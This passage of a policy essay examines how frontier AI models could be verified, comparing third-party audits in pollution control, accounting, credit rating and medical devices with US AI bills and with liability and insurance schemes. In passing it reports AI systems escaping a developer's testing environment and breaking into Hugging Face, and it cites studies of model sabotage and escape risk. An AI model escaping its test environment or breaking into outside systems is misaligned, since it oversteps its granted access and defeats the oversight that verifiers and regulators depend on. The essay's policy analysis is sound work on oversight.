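The researchers also sent engineers to measure pollution at a sample of the plants under the old system, and found that 29% of audits had falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. For particulate matter, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit, while the true figure was 59%. Auditors placed nearly three-quarters of plants just below the limit, but the engineers found only 19% there.

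Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, which implies that false reports fell from 29% to about 6%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the rules rather than from better auditors.

The plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. The regulator had cut off water or electricity to almost 10% of plants in the year before the study, so plants had good reason to fear an honest report.

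The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that linking pay to accuracy helped in its own right. 3ie, an organisation that promotes impact evaluation, attributes the reform's success partly to local conditions: a court oversaw pollution control, citizens campaigned on it, and industry and auditors agreed that the old system had failed. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state, using software that prevents officials and auditors from choosing who audits whom.

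A simple calculation helps explain why the package worked. Suppose an auditor gains G by falsifying a report, mainly by keeping the client. A repeat check exposes the false report with probability q, and the auditor then loses L in penalties and future business. Lying pays only if:

G > q × L

If a report has a 20% chance of being checked, the verifier's loss from being caught lying (L) has to be more than five times its gain from the lie (G) to deter it. If an AI verifier expects to earn $10 million a year from a developer for five years, G is $50 million, so L would have to exceed $250 million, which may be more than the verifier is worth. Random assignment makes G very small instead, because a lenient report no longer wins the auditor any work.

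### Enron and the audit of auditors

Financial auditing is the most common precedent for AI audits, and the collapse of the energy company Enron did the most to shape its current rules. Enron used a network of partnerships to hide debts and inflate its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved the accounts until shortly before Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, including consulting. When one of Andersen's accounting experts objected to Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account.

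Andersen collapsed too, after its staff shredded Enron documents and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then nearly all of the firm's clients and staff had left. Protecting a client that had provided less than 1% of its revenue was disastrous for the firm, but it made more sense for the Houston partners whose careers depended on Enron. A verifier's concern for its reputation may therefore not restrain the people who write its reports.

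The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a private non-profit body under government supervision. The board registers audit firms, sets standards, inspects samples of their work and punishes misconduct. Listed companies and brokers pay for it through a compulsory levy, so audit firms can't withhold its funding. The Act also barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and required the lead partner on each account to change every five years.

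Congress left the central conflict of interest in place, since companies still choose and pay their auditors. It did not require companies to change audit firms periodically, although three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, had testified in favour of this, according to Duflo and colleagues.

Some evidence suggests that inspecting auditors improves their work. Several governments refused to let the board inspect audit firms on their territory, even firms that audited companies listed in the United States. The accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared these firms with foreign firms that the board could inspect. The firms open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. The study was not a randomised experiment, and the countries that admitted inspectors may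 have differed in other ways.

Inspectors still find many faults. They concluded that auditors had lacked enough evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The rate for all audits is probably lower, because inspectors deliberately pick many risky ones. Inspection also depends on auditors not knowing in advance which audits will be checked. Between 2015 and 2017, leaders at the audit firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect, and staff rechecked the paperwork. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty.

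### Rating agencies before 2008

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors originally paid for the ratings, but in the early 1970s the agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds, starting with Moody's in 1970 and followed by Standard & Poor's in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. They found that Moody's gave higher ratings than Standard & Poor's while only Moody's charged issuers. After Standard & Poor's switched, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

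The conflict became more dangerous when banks began packaging thousands of mortgages into complex securities. A few banks issued most of these securities and could take their business to another rating agency. American law also encouraged or required many institutions to hold highly rated securities, so a top rating was worth a great deal to the issuer even if investors doubted it. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

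Conflict of interest was only one cause of the rating agencies' errors. Their models relied on data from years in which American house prices had not fallen sharply nationwide, so an honest agency using them would also have made large errors. But research that Duflo and colleagues cite suggests that bias contributed too. At one agency, the team that monitored existing securities judged them more accurately than the business-oriented team that had issued the ratings. Another study compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

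In May 2010 the Senate voted for a plan similar to the one the researchers were testing in Gujarat. A public board would have assigned an agency to rate each new complex security, so that the bank selling it could not pick a lenient one. The final law required regulators to study the idea first. They published the study in 2012 but never set up the assignment system.

### Breast implants and European product law

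In the European Union, a manufacturer must obtain a certificate from a notified body before selling a risky medical device. A notified body is an organisation that a national government has approved to assess products, and most are private. The manufacturer can choose one in any member state and pays its fees.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants under this system. Its notified body, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, approved the design file and checked the factory's quality system. PIP then filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and never examined the implants themselves or the business records that might have shown what PIP was buying. French officials discovered the fraud when they inspected the factory in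 March 2010. By then about 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants. A court later sent the company's founder to prison.

The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that the law had not generally required notified bodies to make surprise visits or test devices. They had to investigate further only if evidence suggested that a device might not comply. The case exposed a weakness in the standard as well as a possible conflict of interest. TÜV Rheinland had certified a system of documents, and PIP could keep those documents in order while using a different gel.

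Newer EU medical device rules require unannounced visits and stricter approval of notified bodies. They also created a shortage of these bodies, which had to qualify again just as manufacturers needed new certificates for old devices. In 2023 the EU extended the deadlines for many existing devices to 2027 or 2028 so that hospitals would not lose useful products. Governments can raise the quality of verifiers quickly only if enough verifiers can meet the new standard.

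The EU's AI Act takes its conformity assessment from this branch of law. Before selling a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, a provider must show that it meets requirements on data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. For most of the standalone uses listed in the Act, including hiring and credit scoring, the provider does the assessment itself. A notified body assesses some biometric systems, as well as AI built into products that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices. A provider that substantially modifies a system must repeat the assessment, except for changes it specified in advance.

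The Act originally applied these duties to standalone high-risk systems from August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, because the technical standards that companies would follow were not ready.

Frontier models do not need a certificate from a notified body. The developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, under the supervision of the Commission's AI Office. Under the accompanying code of practice, developers are expected to bring in independent evaluators in many cases, unless they have looked for qualified ones and found none.

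### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American plan for verifying frontier models is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill introduced by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It grew out of a broader draft they had negotiated for months. According to LawAI, a legal research group, Obernolte wanted a Democratic partner for a law that would override state AI rules, and Trahan said the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had persuaded her to join him.

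The bill's duties increase with the size of the developer:

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; undergo an annual audit |
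| Very large frontier | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Retain a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

A new official in the Commerce Department, the Under Secretary for AI Security, could raise these thresholds but not lower them. Raising them would help if ordinary models grew past the computing threshold, but not if better algorithms let a developer train a dangerous model with less computing power.

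The annual audit and the continuing assessment have different purposes. In the audit, an outside firm checks whether a developer has followed its own safety framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the fee can't depend on the result.

The verifier, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation (IVO), judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. Its review also covers models the developer uses only internally. The developer must give the IVO unredacted records and access to staff and systems. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot negotiate changes before officials see it. The developer has 14 days to say how it will respond, and the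 IVO then has a week to judge whether the response is adequate. If new information undermines an earlier finding, the IVO must report this within seven days.

To obtain a licence, an applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its proposed tests and methods for approval. The government must revoke the licence if the verifier loses its independence, if its methods become obsolete, or if models it verified turn out to lack acceptable safeguards. In the last case, the verifier can keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer failed to act.

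These rules are stricter than those that governed Enron's auditors, but they leave the conflict of interest tested in Gujarat mostly in place. The developer still chooses its IVO, and even with a flat fee, it can reward leniency with another contract. The bill does not require random assignment or a central pool of fees. The government can order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, which is the closest the bill comes to Gujarat's repeat checks. It could order these assessments at random, but the bill does not require it to.

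Verifiers would also be largely protected from lawsuits. If a model they assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue them only over death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This protection may attract firms to a business in which one lawsuit could otherwise ruin them. It also reduces L in the calculation above, which would then consist mostly of the loss of the licence and future work.

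The standard is vague. Safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with certain weapons, serious misconduct by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. An IVO would have to estimate both the chance of such an incident and the value of everything people might do with the model. The bill sets no maximum risk, so a large enough estimate of the benefits could justify almost any level of risk.

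An unfavourable report would not by itself stop a release, and the bill lists no specific penalty for rejecting an IVO's recommendations. But if an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order with evidence. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days. Each renewal would require new findings, and a federal court could review the order. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and deliberate violations could lead to prison.

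This would be the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. An order stating its reasons and the conditions for lifting it would replace the kind of unpublished export-control letter that took Anthropic's models offline in June. States could not impose new transparency, auditing or incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names laws in California, New York and Illinois as the main targets.

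The sponsors present the bill as a single national standard that spares smaller companies. Co-sponsor Erin Houchin also cited an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). OpenAI endorsed the plan in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026). Germer's *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (2026) calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight will begin too late unless developers keep records as events happen and verification is truly independent.

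The bill, H.R. 9925, has not become law. The House received it on 23 July and referred it to two committees, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no further action. Even if the committees approve it, a vote might not follow soon. Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

### Anthropic's draft bill

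On 16 October, *Politico* published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill also relies on outside evaluators and uses similar thresholds for catastrophic harm, but it gives the government much less control over the evaluators and the models.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that evaluators under the draft would register with the Commerce Department and could take payment from developers if the amount did not depend on the result. They would have 72 hours to tell the department about an imminent risk. But they would need no licence and could certify themselves, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). The department would have no power to set standards for them later. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer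 the least troublesome audit at the lowest price. Something close to this happened in Gujarat, even though auditors there needed government certification and technical qualifications.

Anthropic's draft also gives the courts a larger role than the FRONTIER Act, under which the Secretary could suspend a model first and defend the decision afterwards. The department would instead have to persuade a federal court before stopping a model. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

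There is a reasonable case for involving a court, since the government had recently shut down Anthropic's models without publishing its reasons. Requiring a judge's approval before an order takes effect protects better against political misuse than having a judge review the order later. But it delays action in an emergency, when officials may have only incomplete evidence. A court could shorten the delay by granting a brief temporary order on weaker evidence and holding a full hearing within days.

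Hashim acknowledges that the draft's provisions on company security, escaped models and automated AI research improve on the FRONTIER Act. He objects most to the draft combining weak federal rules with a ban on stronger state ones. In June, Anthropic had said that state rules should stand unless Congress passed legislation at least as rigorous as the company's own proposals (Quartz, 2026).

Anthropic at first defended the bill as expressing the framework it had published in June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). After several days of criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

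### Private markets and public evaluators

The idea of licensing private verifiers for AI owes much to the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield. In 2019 she and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed what they called regulatory markets. The government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators to work out how companies should achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. Regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government could revoke the licence of any that failed to deliver the required outcomes.

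The FRONTIER Act uses part of this design, in that each IVO would propose its own methods. Hadfield would address the conflict of interest by having the government measure results instead of trusting reports. That is plausible for self-driving cars, which have enough minor accidents to compare one regulator's clients with another's. It works poorly for rare catastrophes. If a lax regulator doubled the annual risk of disaster from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, officials would probably see no disaster under either regulator for many decades.

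Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han modelled such a market mathematically to study how the government should pay private regulators. They found that paying only for violations caught could backfire, because companies would learn to behave safely when their regulator was watching closely, leaving it with nothing to catch and little reason to invest in better methods. They recommend paying regulators by default and withholding the money if they miss a danger they should have detected. The FRONTIER Act's rule on revoking licences works in a similar way, but the government would need its own way to discover what a verifier had missed.

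In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues published a plan for what they call frontier AI auditing. Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, leads AVERI, a non-profit that promotes such audits. Auditors would have secure access to confidential information, check a developer's safety claims, and compare its practices with outside standards. They would examine the company as well as its models, since weak security or poor internal decisions can make a well-tested model dangerous.

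The plan grades audits on four assurance levels, from a limited review of particular systems over a fixed period to continuous verification designed to detect deliberate deception by the developer. Readers could then tell how much confidence an audit deserves. PIP's customers could not tell from the certificate on its implants that the inspectors had never tested one. The highest levels still need technical research, so a law could not yet require them.

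Merlin Stein, Milan Gandhi and colleagues argue for a larger public role in auditing. They studied when governments do the auditing themselves in nine industries, and concluded that public auditors make more sense when failures could be severe, the information is sensitive and claims are expensive to verify. All three conditions apply to the most dangerous tests of frontier models, especially those that require access to the weights or internal workings. A government body can also use classified information about weapons that no private firm should hold.

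They would leave other tasks to private firms under public supervision. These include reviews of company governance and security, which resemble audits in other industries, and tests that need only ordinary access to a model. They estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of staff for the public share of the work.

Public evaluators don't depend on fees from the companies they examine, but they face political pressure. Ministers may want to help a national champion or punish a company they dislike, and the American testing centre has recently lost senior staff to the White House. A government could reduce the risk of bias from both fees and politics by having public and private evaluators repeat samples of each other's tests.

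### Whether enough experts exist

All these designs assume that outsiders can judge whether a frontier model is safe. Some clearly can do useful work. The evaluator METR has reviewed Anthropic's argument about sabotage, and Britain's AI Security Institute has recreated and explained some of Mythos 5's dangerous behaviour. Both needed the developer's cooperation to examine the models.

If five developers qualified as very large and each needed a permanent team of 20 specialists, the work would require only 100 people, compared with the more than 1,300 in the FAA's certification service. But few people understand how developers train and secure frontier models, and many of them work for those developers or hold their shares. A strict independence rule would exclude some of the best candidates, but former employees could end up judging their old colleagues if the rule were too loose. A sensible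 compromise would be to require verifiers to sell their shares in developers and wait a fixed period before assessing a former employer.

Better recruitment would not solve the measurement problem. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that even with extensive research, evaluators struggle to design tests that reliably measure what they want to know. Pollution auditors in Gujarat used standard instruments and checked readings against a fixed legal limit, so a second engineer could show that a reading was false. Two honest AI evaluators might run the same tests and disagree about whether the safeguards are adequate. If the government paid them for agreeing with a repeat assessment, they might learn to give the expected answer.

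Repeat checks would work better for the parts of an assessment that have a definite answer. An inspector can find out whether the verifier ran the tests it reported, whether another team gets the same scores, and whether the verifier tested the model that the developer released. Such checks would probably have exposed the worst auditors in Gujarat and the wrong gel at PIP.

The FRONTIER Act accounts for the shortage in a way that could weaken the Act. Very large developers would not have to retain an IVO until a year after the government licensed the first one able to do the work. If nobody qualified, the requirement would never take effect. The bill also requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on how many IVOs exist and how independent they are, so Congress would at least learn of the problem.

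A small market would make the conflict of interest worse. Enron was a minor client for Andersen as a whole, but a verifier with three clients could lose a third of its income by offending one of them. With so few developers, a central pool would be easy to administer. The government could charge each developer a fixed levy, assign the verifiers itself and move them to a different developer every few years. Verifiers would lose some knowledge of each company when they moved, and random assignment would require several verifiers that could assess any developer. Until those exist, a public evaluator could do the most sensitive tests. Insurers might provide another check, since they lose money when a client causes harm.

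## Liability and insurance

A developer that expects to pay for the harm its model causes has a reason to hold back a dangerous release, even if it doesn't need anyone's permission. Liability leaves the decision to the developer, which usually knows most about the model, and no official has to define a passing test result in advance. But liability is a weak deterrent if victims can't prove their case or the developer can't afford to pay them.

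### Negligence, strict liability and compulsory cover

Under negligence, an injured person has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. In theory, a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. A $2 million filter that cut the chance of a $1 billion accident by one percentage point would prevent $10 million of expected harm, so a developer that left it out would be negligent. Trout (2025) explains in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that courts in practice mostly compare a defendant with the best practice in its industry. If no developer uses the filter, leaving it out may count as reasonable.

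Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm even if it was careful. It gains from any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, including one that no rival has adopted. American law applies strict liability to manufacturing defects, such as a badly made brake. For design defects, the policy writer Dean Ball notes in *How Should AI Liability Work?*, judges tend to follow a 1998 guide that weighs a product's risks against its usefulness, a test closer to negligence. A model's dangerous behaviour would usually be a matter of design, so strict liability for AI would probably need new legislation.

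Neither rule works well on a company that can't pay. Suppose a start-up worth $100 million wants to release a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 billion in damage. The expected harm is $10 million, but the start-up can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only:

0.001 × $100 million = $100,000

Suppose a firm has a 0.1% chance of causing $10 billion in harm but less than $1 billion in assets. It would reject a $1 million safeguard that removed the whole risk, because its own expected loss is less than $1 million. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. If the law made it buy $10 billion of insurance, the insurer would charge at least $10 million for the risk, and much less once the safeguard was in place, so the firm would save money by buying the safeguard.

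Insurance can also make people careless because someone else pays for their mistakes, a problem called moral hazard. Insurers counter it by making customers bear part of each loss, inspecting them, charging risky ones more and requiring precautions. They can also refuse to insure a customer, so where the law requires developers to have insurance before releasing a model, a developer that no insurer will accept can't lawfully release one.

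### The nuclear pool

In the 1950s American insurers would not offer enough cover for a reactor accident, and companies would not build reactors without it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited what the industry could owe and guaranteed some money for victims. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the amounts as of July 2025:

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
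|---|---|---|
| Primary insurance | Private insurers | $500 million per site |
| Industry pool | Owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme | About $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners | About $7.9 million per reactor, or $750 million |
| Anything further | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

The first three layers total a little over $16 billion. Owners pay into the pool only after an accident uses up the primary insurance, and they then share the excess equally, whoever caused the accident. The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes the pool as self-insurance by the industry.

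Victims depend on Congress for compensation beyond the cap. They can't claim on their own insurance, because all American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents. In 2016 Japan's government estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at about ¥21.5 trillion, roughly $190 billion at the time. More than half of this was for compensation and cleaning up the surrounding land, and that portion alone was several times what the American pool could pay.

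The scheme has worked for a smaller accident. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers quickly advanced living expenses to families who had left the area. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within the $140 million of primary insurance then available. No accident has yet required money from the industry pool.

The sole insurer for the primary layer, American Nuclear Insurers, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and bases premiums partly on what it finds. The pool also gives every owner a financial interest in the safety of other owners' reactors. It is hard to tell how much harm either arrangement has prevented, because a government regulator licenses and inspects the same plants.

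### The vaccine fund

In the early 1980s, American parents filed many lawsuits over brain damage they attributed to the whooping cough vaccine. Several makers stopped producing it, and others raised their prices sharply. Congress responded in 1986 with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act, which set up a compensation programme that opened two years later.

A person who believes that a covered vaccine injured them must file a claim against the federal government before suing the maker. An official table lists recognised injuries and how soon after vaccination each must appear. If the injury fits the table, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government shows another cause. For other injuries, the claimant has to prove that the vaccine was the cause. Payments for pain and suffering can't exceed $250,000. Claimants who are unhappy with the outcome can then sue the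 maker, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that they can't argue that the vaccine's design was defective.

The money comes from a tax of 75 cents on each dose for every disease it prevents, so the tax on a measles, mumps and rubella dose is $2.25. By 2025 the programme had paid out about $5 billion.

The tax is the same for safer and riskier vaccines, so it gives makers no reason to make their vaccines safer. Trout criticises such flat levies, using the American oil spill fund as his example, and thinks they are reasonable only alongside strict regulation. Vaccines have that regulation, since the FDA must approve each one. A similar shield for AI developers would remove the pressure of lawsuits with no approval process to replace it. The table of injuries is a more promising idea to borrow, because it spares victims a scientific dispute that few could afford.

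### Whether insurers make their customers safer

Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can sometimes regulate safety better than government can, because they are better at collecting the information needed to set standards. Some of the best evidence comes from underground fuel tanks. Michigan had a public fund that paid for cleaning up leaks, then switched to private insurance. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2009), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, estimate that the change cut leaks by more than 20%, or more than 3,000 over eight years, and saved over $400 million. Private insurers charged more for leak-prone tanks, so owners closed or replaced them. The study compares two ways of paying for leaks, so it can't show what would have happened with no cover.

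A 2001 Texas law tested compulsory insurance for judgment-proof firms by making oil drillers buy cover for damage beyond their own assets. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that small drillers then had much better environmental records and produced less. Violations of water protection rules fell among small firms but not large ones, and the worst offenders left the market, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). The theory predicts this pattern, since large firms already had enough assets at risk to give them a reason to prevent damage.

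The law did not solve the problem of old wells, which cost money to plug and earn nothing afterwards. Texas now has a record backlog of more than 11,000 wells without a solvent owner (*Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans*, Insurance Journal, 2026). *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, finds that US owners often sell low-earning wells to firms with lower revenues, which are less likely to plug them. Regulators may also hesitate to act against a firm if enforcement would bankrupt it and leave taxpayers with the clean-up, a pattern that *Too Liable To Regulate* (Macey, Baer and Drall, 2026) documents in fossil fuels.

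Cybersecurity is a closer parallel to AI, and the results are discouraging. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that insurers rely on long questionnaires that miss important technical details, partly because customers dislike closer inspection. Most premiums depend on a company's revenue or industry, so a firm that improves its security may save little. The lawyers insurers provide after an attack sometimes discourage investigators from recording which safeguards were in place, because a plaintiff could use the record. This reduces liability but not harm, and it deprives insurers of data they need.

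Cyber insurers have still made money, which shows that an insurer can price a risk well enough to profit from it while doing little to reduce it. The NotPetya attack of 2017 cost insurers about $3 billion, yet by Trout's figures American cyber insurers paid out only about 32 cents per dollar of premium that year.

Insurers often stop covering risks they can't price. Affordable terrorism cover disappeared after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and returned only after the government intervened.

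Trout, who works for an AI insurer, finds that insurers tend to reduce harm most when they specialise in one industry and cover a few large customers against disasters that would hurt outsiders. Mutuals, insurers owned by their customers, have the best record. Strict liability also helps because it leaves less room for legal manoeuvres and makes preventing accidents the better investment.

### Insurers in place of hired auditors

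The FRONTIER Act would let developers choose and pay their own verifiers. Weil (2026) argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that Congress should instead require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that wrongly judges a developer safe has to pay the resulting claims, whereas a lenient verifier mainly risks its reputation and licence.

Weil points to Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical products in 1894 with backing from fire insurers. The insurers needed honest results because they paid when buildings burned. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, and Weil thinks this still works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it could hurt. Much of the danger from frontier models falls on people who never chose to use them, so customers would put less pressure on an AI verifier to be strict.

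Under Weil's plan, the government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims. Insurers would hire evaluators, write safety conditions into their policies and adjust premiums every year. A new frontier training run or a decision to publish a model's weights would require a new assessment. Developers whose models were hard to evaluate would pay more, which would give them a reason to be transparent. He thinks Congress could do this by amending the FRONTIER Act.

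The plan reduces the conflict of interest but does not remove it. Developers would still choose their insurers, and an insurer could win business by charging too little to cover a disaster that might not happen for decades. The executive who sold the policy might have retired by then. Weil accepts that premiums will not reflect extreme catastrophes, because these would bankrupt the insurer as well as the developer. He proposes requiring insurers to disclose their risk assessments, holding them liable for false ones, and keeping public oversight of the most extreme risks.

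### Exclusions and bills

Insurers are limiting their exposure to AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has produced three clauses that exclude harm arising from generative AI. The broadest excludes injury, property damage and offences such as defamation from general liability policies. Insurers are increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use these clauses, according to *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026). *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that by August there were 2,369 records of such exclusions in force, and no insurer in the ordinary state-regulated market sold replacement cover. By November the exclusions were also spreading through professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered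 for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

Most of these policies belong to businesses that use AI rather than to frontier developers. Munich Re has offered specialist cover for the performance of AI models since 2018, and some underwriters at Lloyd's of London offer it for losses from chatbot errors. But Trout finds that ordinary policies almost always exclude the events that worry governments most, such as the failure of critical infrastructure.

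Legislators have mostly avoided broad new liability for frontier developers. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which relied on liability. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to report risks and safeguards. It caps penalties at $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people. Another California bill, SB 813, would have shielded developers from some lawsuits if they met standards set by an accredited private body, but it failed in 2026. Connecticut passed a milder version that year, under which certification by an approved verifier helps a company in court without fully protecting it. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let people harmed by them sue.

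The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes its maker liable for defects without proof of fault. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that a defect caused an injury, a court can presume the causal link once the victim shows that it is likely.

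### Can anyone insure a frontier model?

Causation may be the hardest problem for AI liability. If a criminal uses a model to find a software flaw and write an attack, the victim may never learn that a model was involved. Even if the victim finds out, the developer can blame the criminal. Presumptions like those in the vaccine table and the EU directive help only when someone can identify the model. Schwarcz and Wolff therefore prefer to start with mandatory incident reports, which would also give insurers the data they lack.

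Insurers have covered new risks that had no record of losses, including satellites and the first nuclear reactors, and they can charge extra for the uncertainty. People in the industry told Trout that a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for a frontier developer might cost 6–10% of the policy limit each year. An average nuclear site pays about $1.5 million for $500 million of cover, or 0.3%. A premium set mainly by uncertainty and company size would discourage a developer from growing too fast, but would give it less incentive to adopt a particular safeguard.

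The possible losses are very large. According to Trout, one company can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial insurance, while Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Trout thinks the largest developers could probably pay for losses that insurers could cover, since they have enormous assets. For them, insurance would be useful mainly because a cautious outsider would examine risks that their own leaders might play down in a race with rivals.

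He would require only the leading developers to carry insurance, with at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes. They could not use an insurer they owned. Because he expects ordinary insurers to refuse policies this large, he wants the government to encourage developers to form a mutual, and to threaten to make insurers create a joint pool if no mutual is formed. Developers would then be liable regardless of fault, but only up to a limit, as reactor owners are.

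Weil also discusses a version of the nuclear pool in which every frontier developer would pay a share of the damages from any catastrophe that one of them caused. With only about five developers, each would have to pay $3 billion to raise $15 billion, compared with $158 million per reactor in the nuclear pool. Each would have good reason to watch the others, but AI developers compete much more directly than electric utilities did and may not want to open their laboratories to rivals.

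For losses that nobody could pay, Weil proposes punitive damages after near misses. Suppose a developer's carelessness creates a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $10 million. It also creates a 1 in 100 chance of a small accident that reveals the same carelessness. A court could make the developer face the full expected cost by adding this penalty after the small accident:

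$10 million ÷ 0.01 = $1 billion

In July 2026, OpenAI's systems broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Weil regards this as a limited failure with the same causes a far worse one would have. But to base punitive damages on the worse failure, a judge would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, and American constitutional law generally disfavours punitive awards more than nine times the actual damages. Large penalties would also give developers a strong reason to hide near misses.

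Open-weight models are the hardest to insure. A developer that gives its model away may have no sales revenue to pay a premium. The insurer can inspect the model before release, but afterwards it can't monitor most users or demand a fix to copies already downloaded, and claims could arrive for years. It might reasonably refuse to cover the release. If insurance were compulsory, that refusal would amount to a ban on publishing the weights. The EU directive avoids this by exempting free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but people harmed by such software then can't hold its developer strictly liable. A foreign developer with no assets in the country where the harm occurs could ignore both the insurance requirement and the court's judgment.

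## Limited release before general release

A developer can also learn about a product by releasing it to a few people first. It then widens access if the results are good enough, ideally by a standard it set in advance. Drug trials follow this pattern as they move from dozens of volunteers to thousands of patients. A small first group limits how many people an undiscovered fault can hurt. The method works best when faults appear quickly and the first users resemble the later ones.

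### How test pilots expand the envelope

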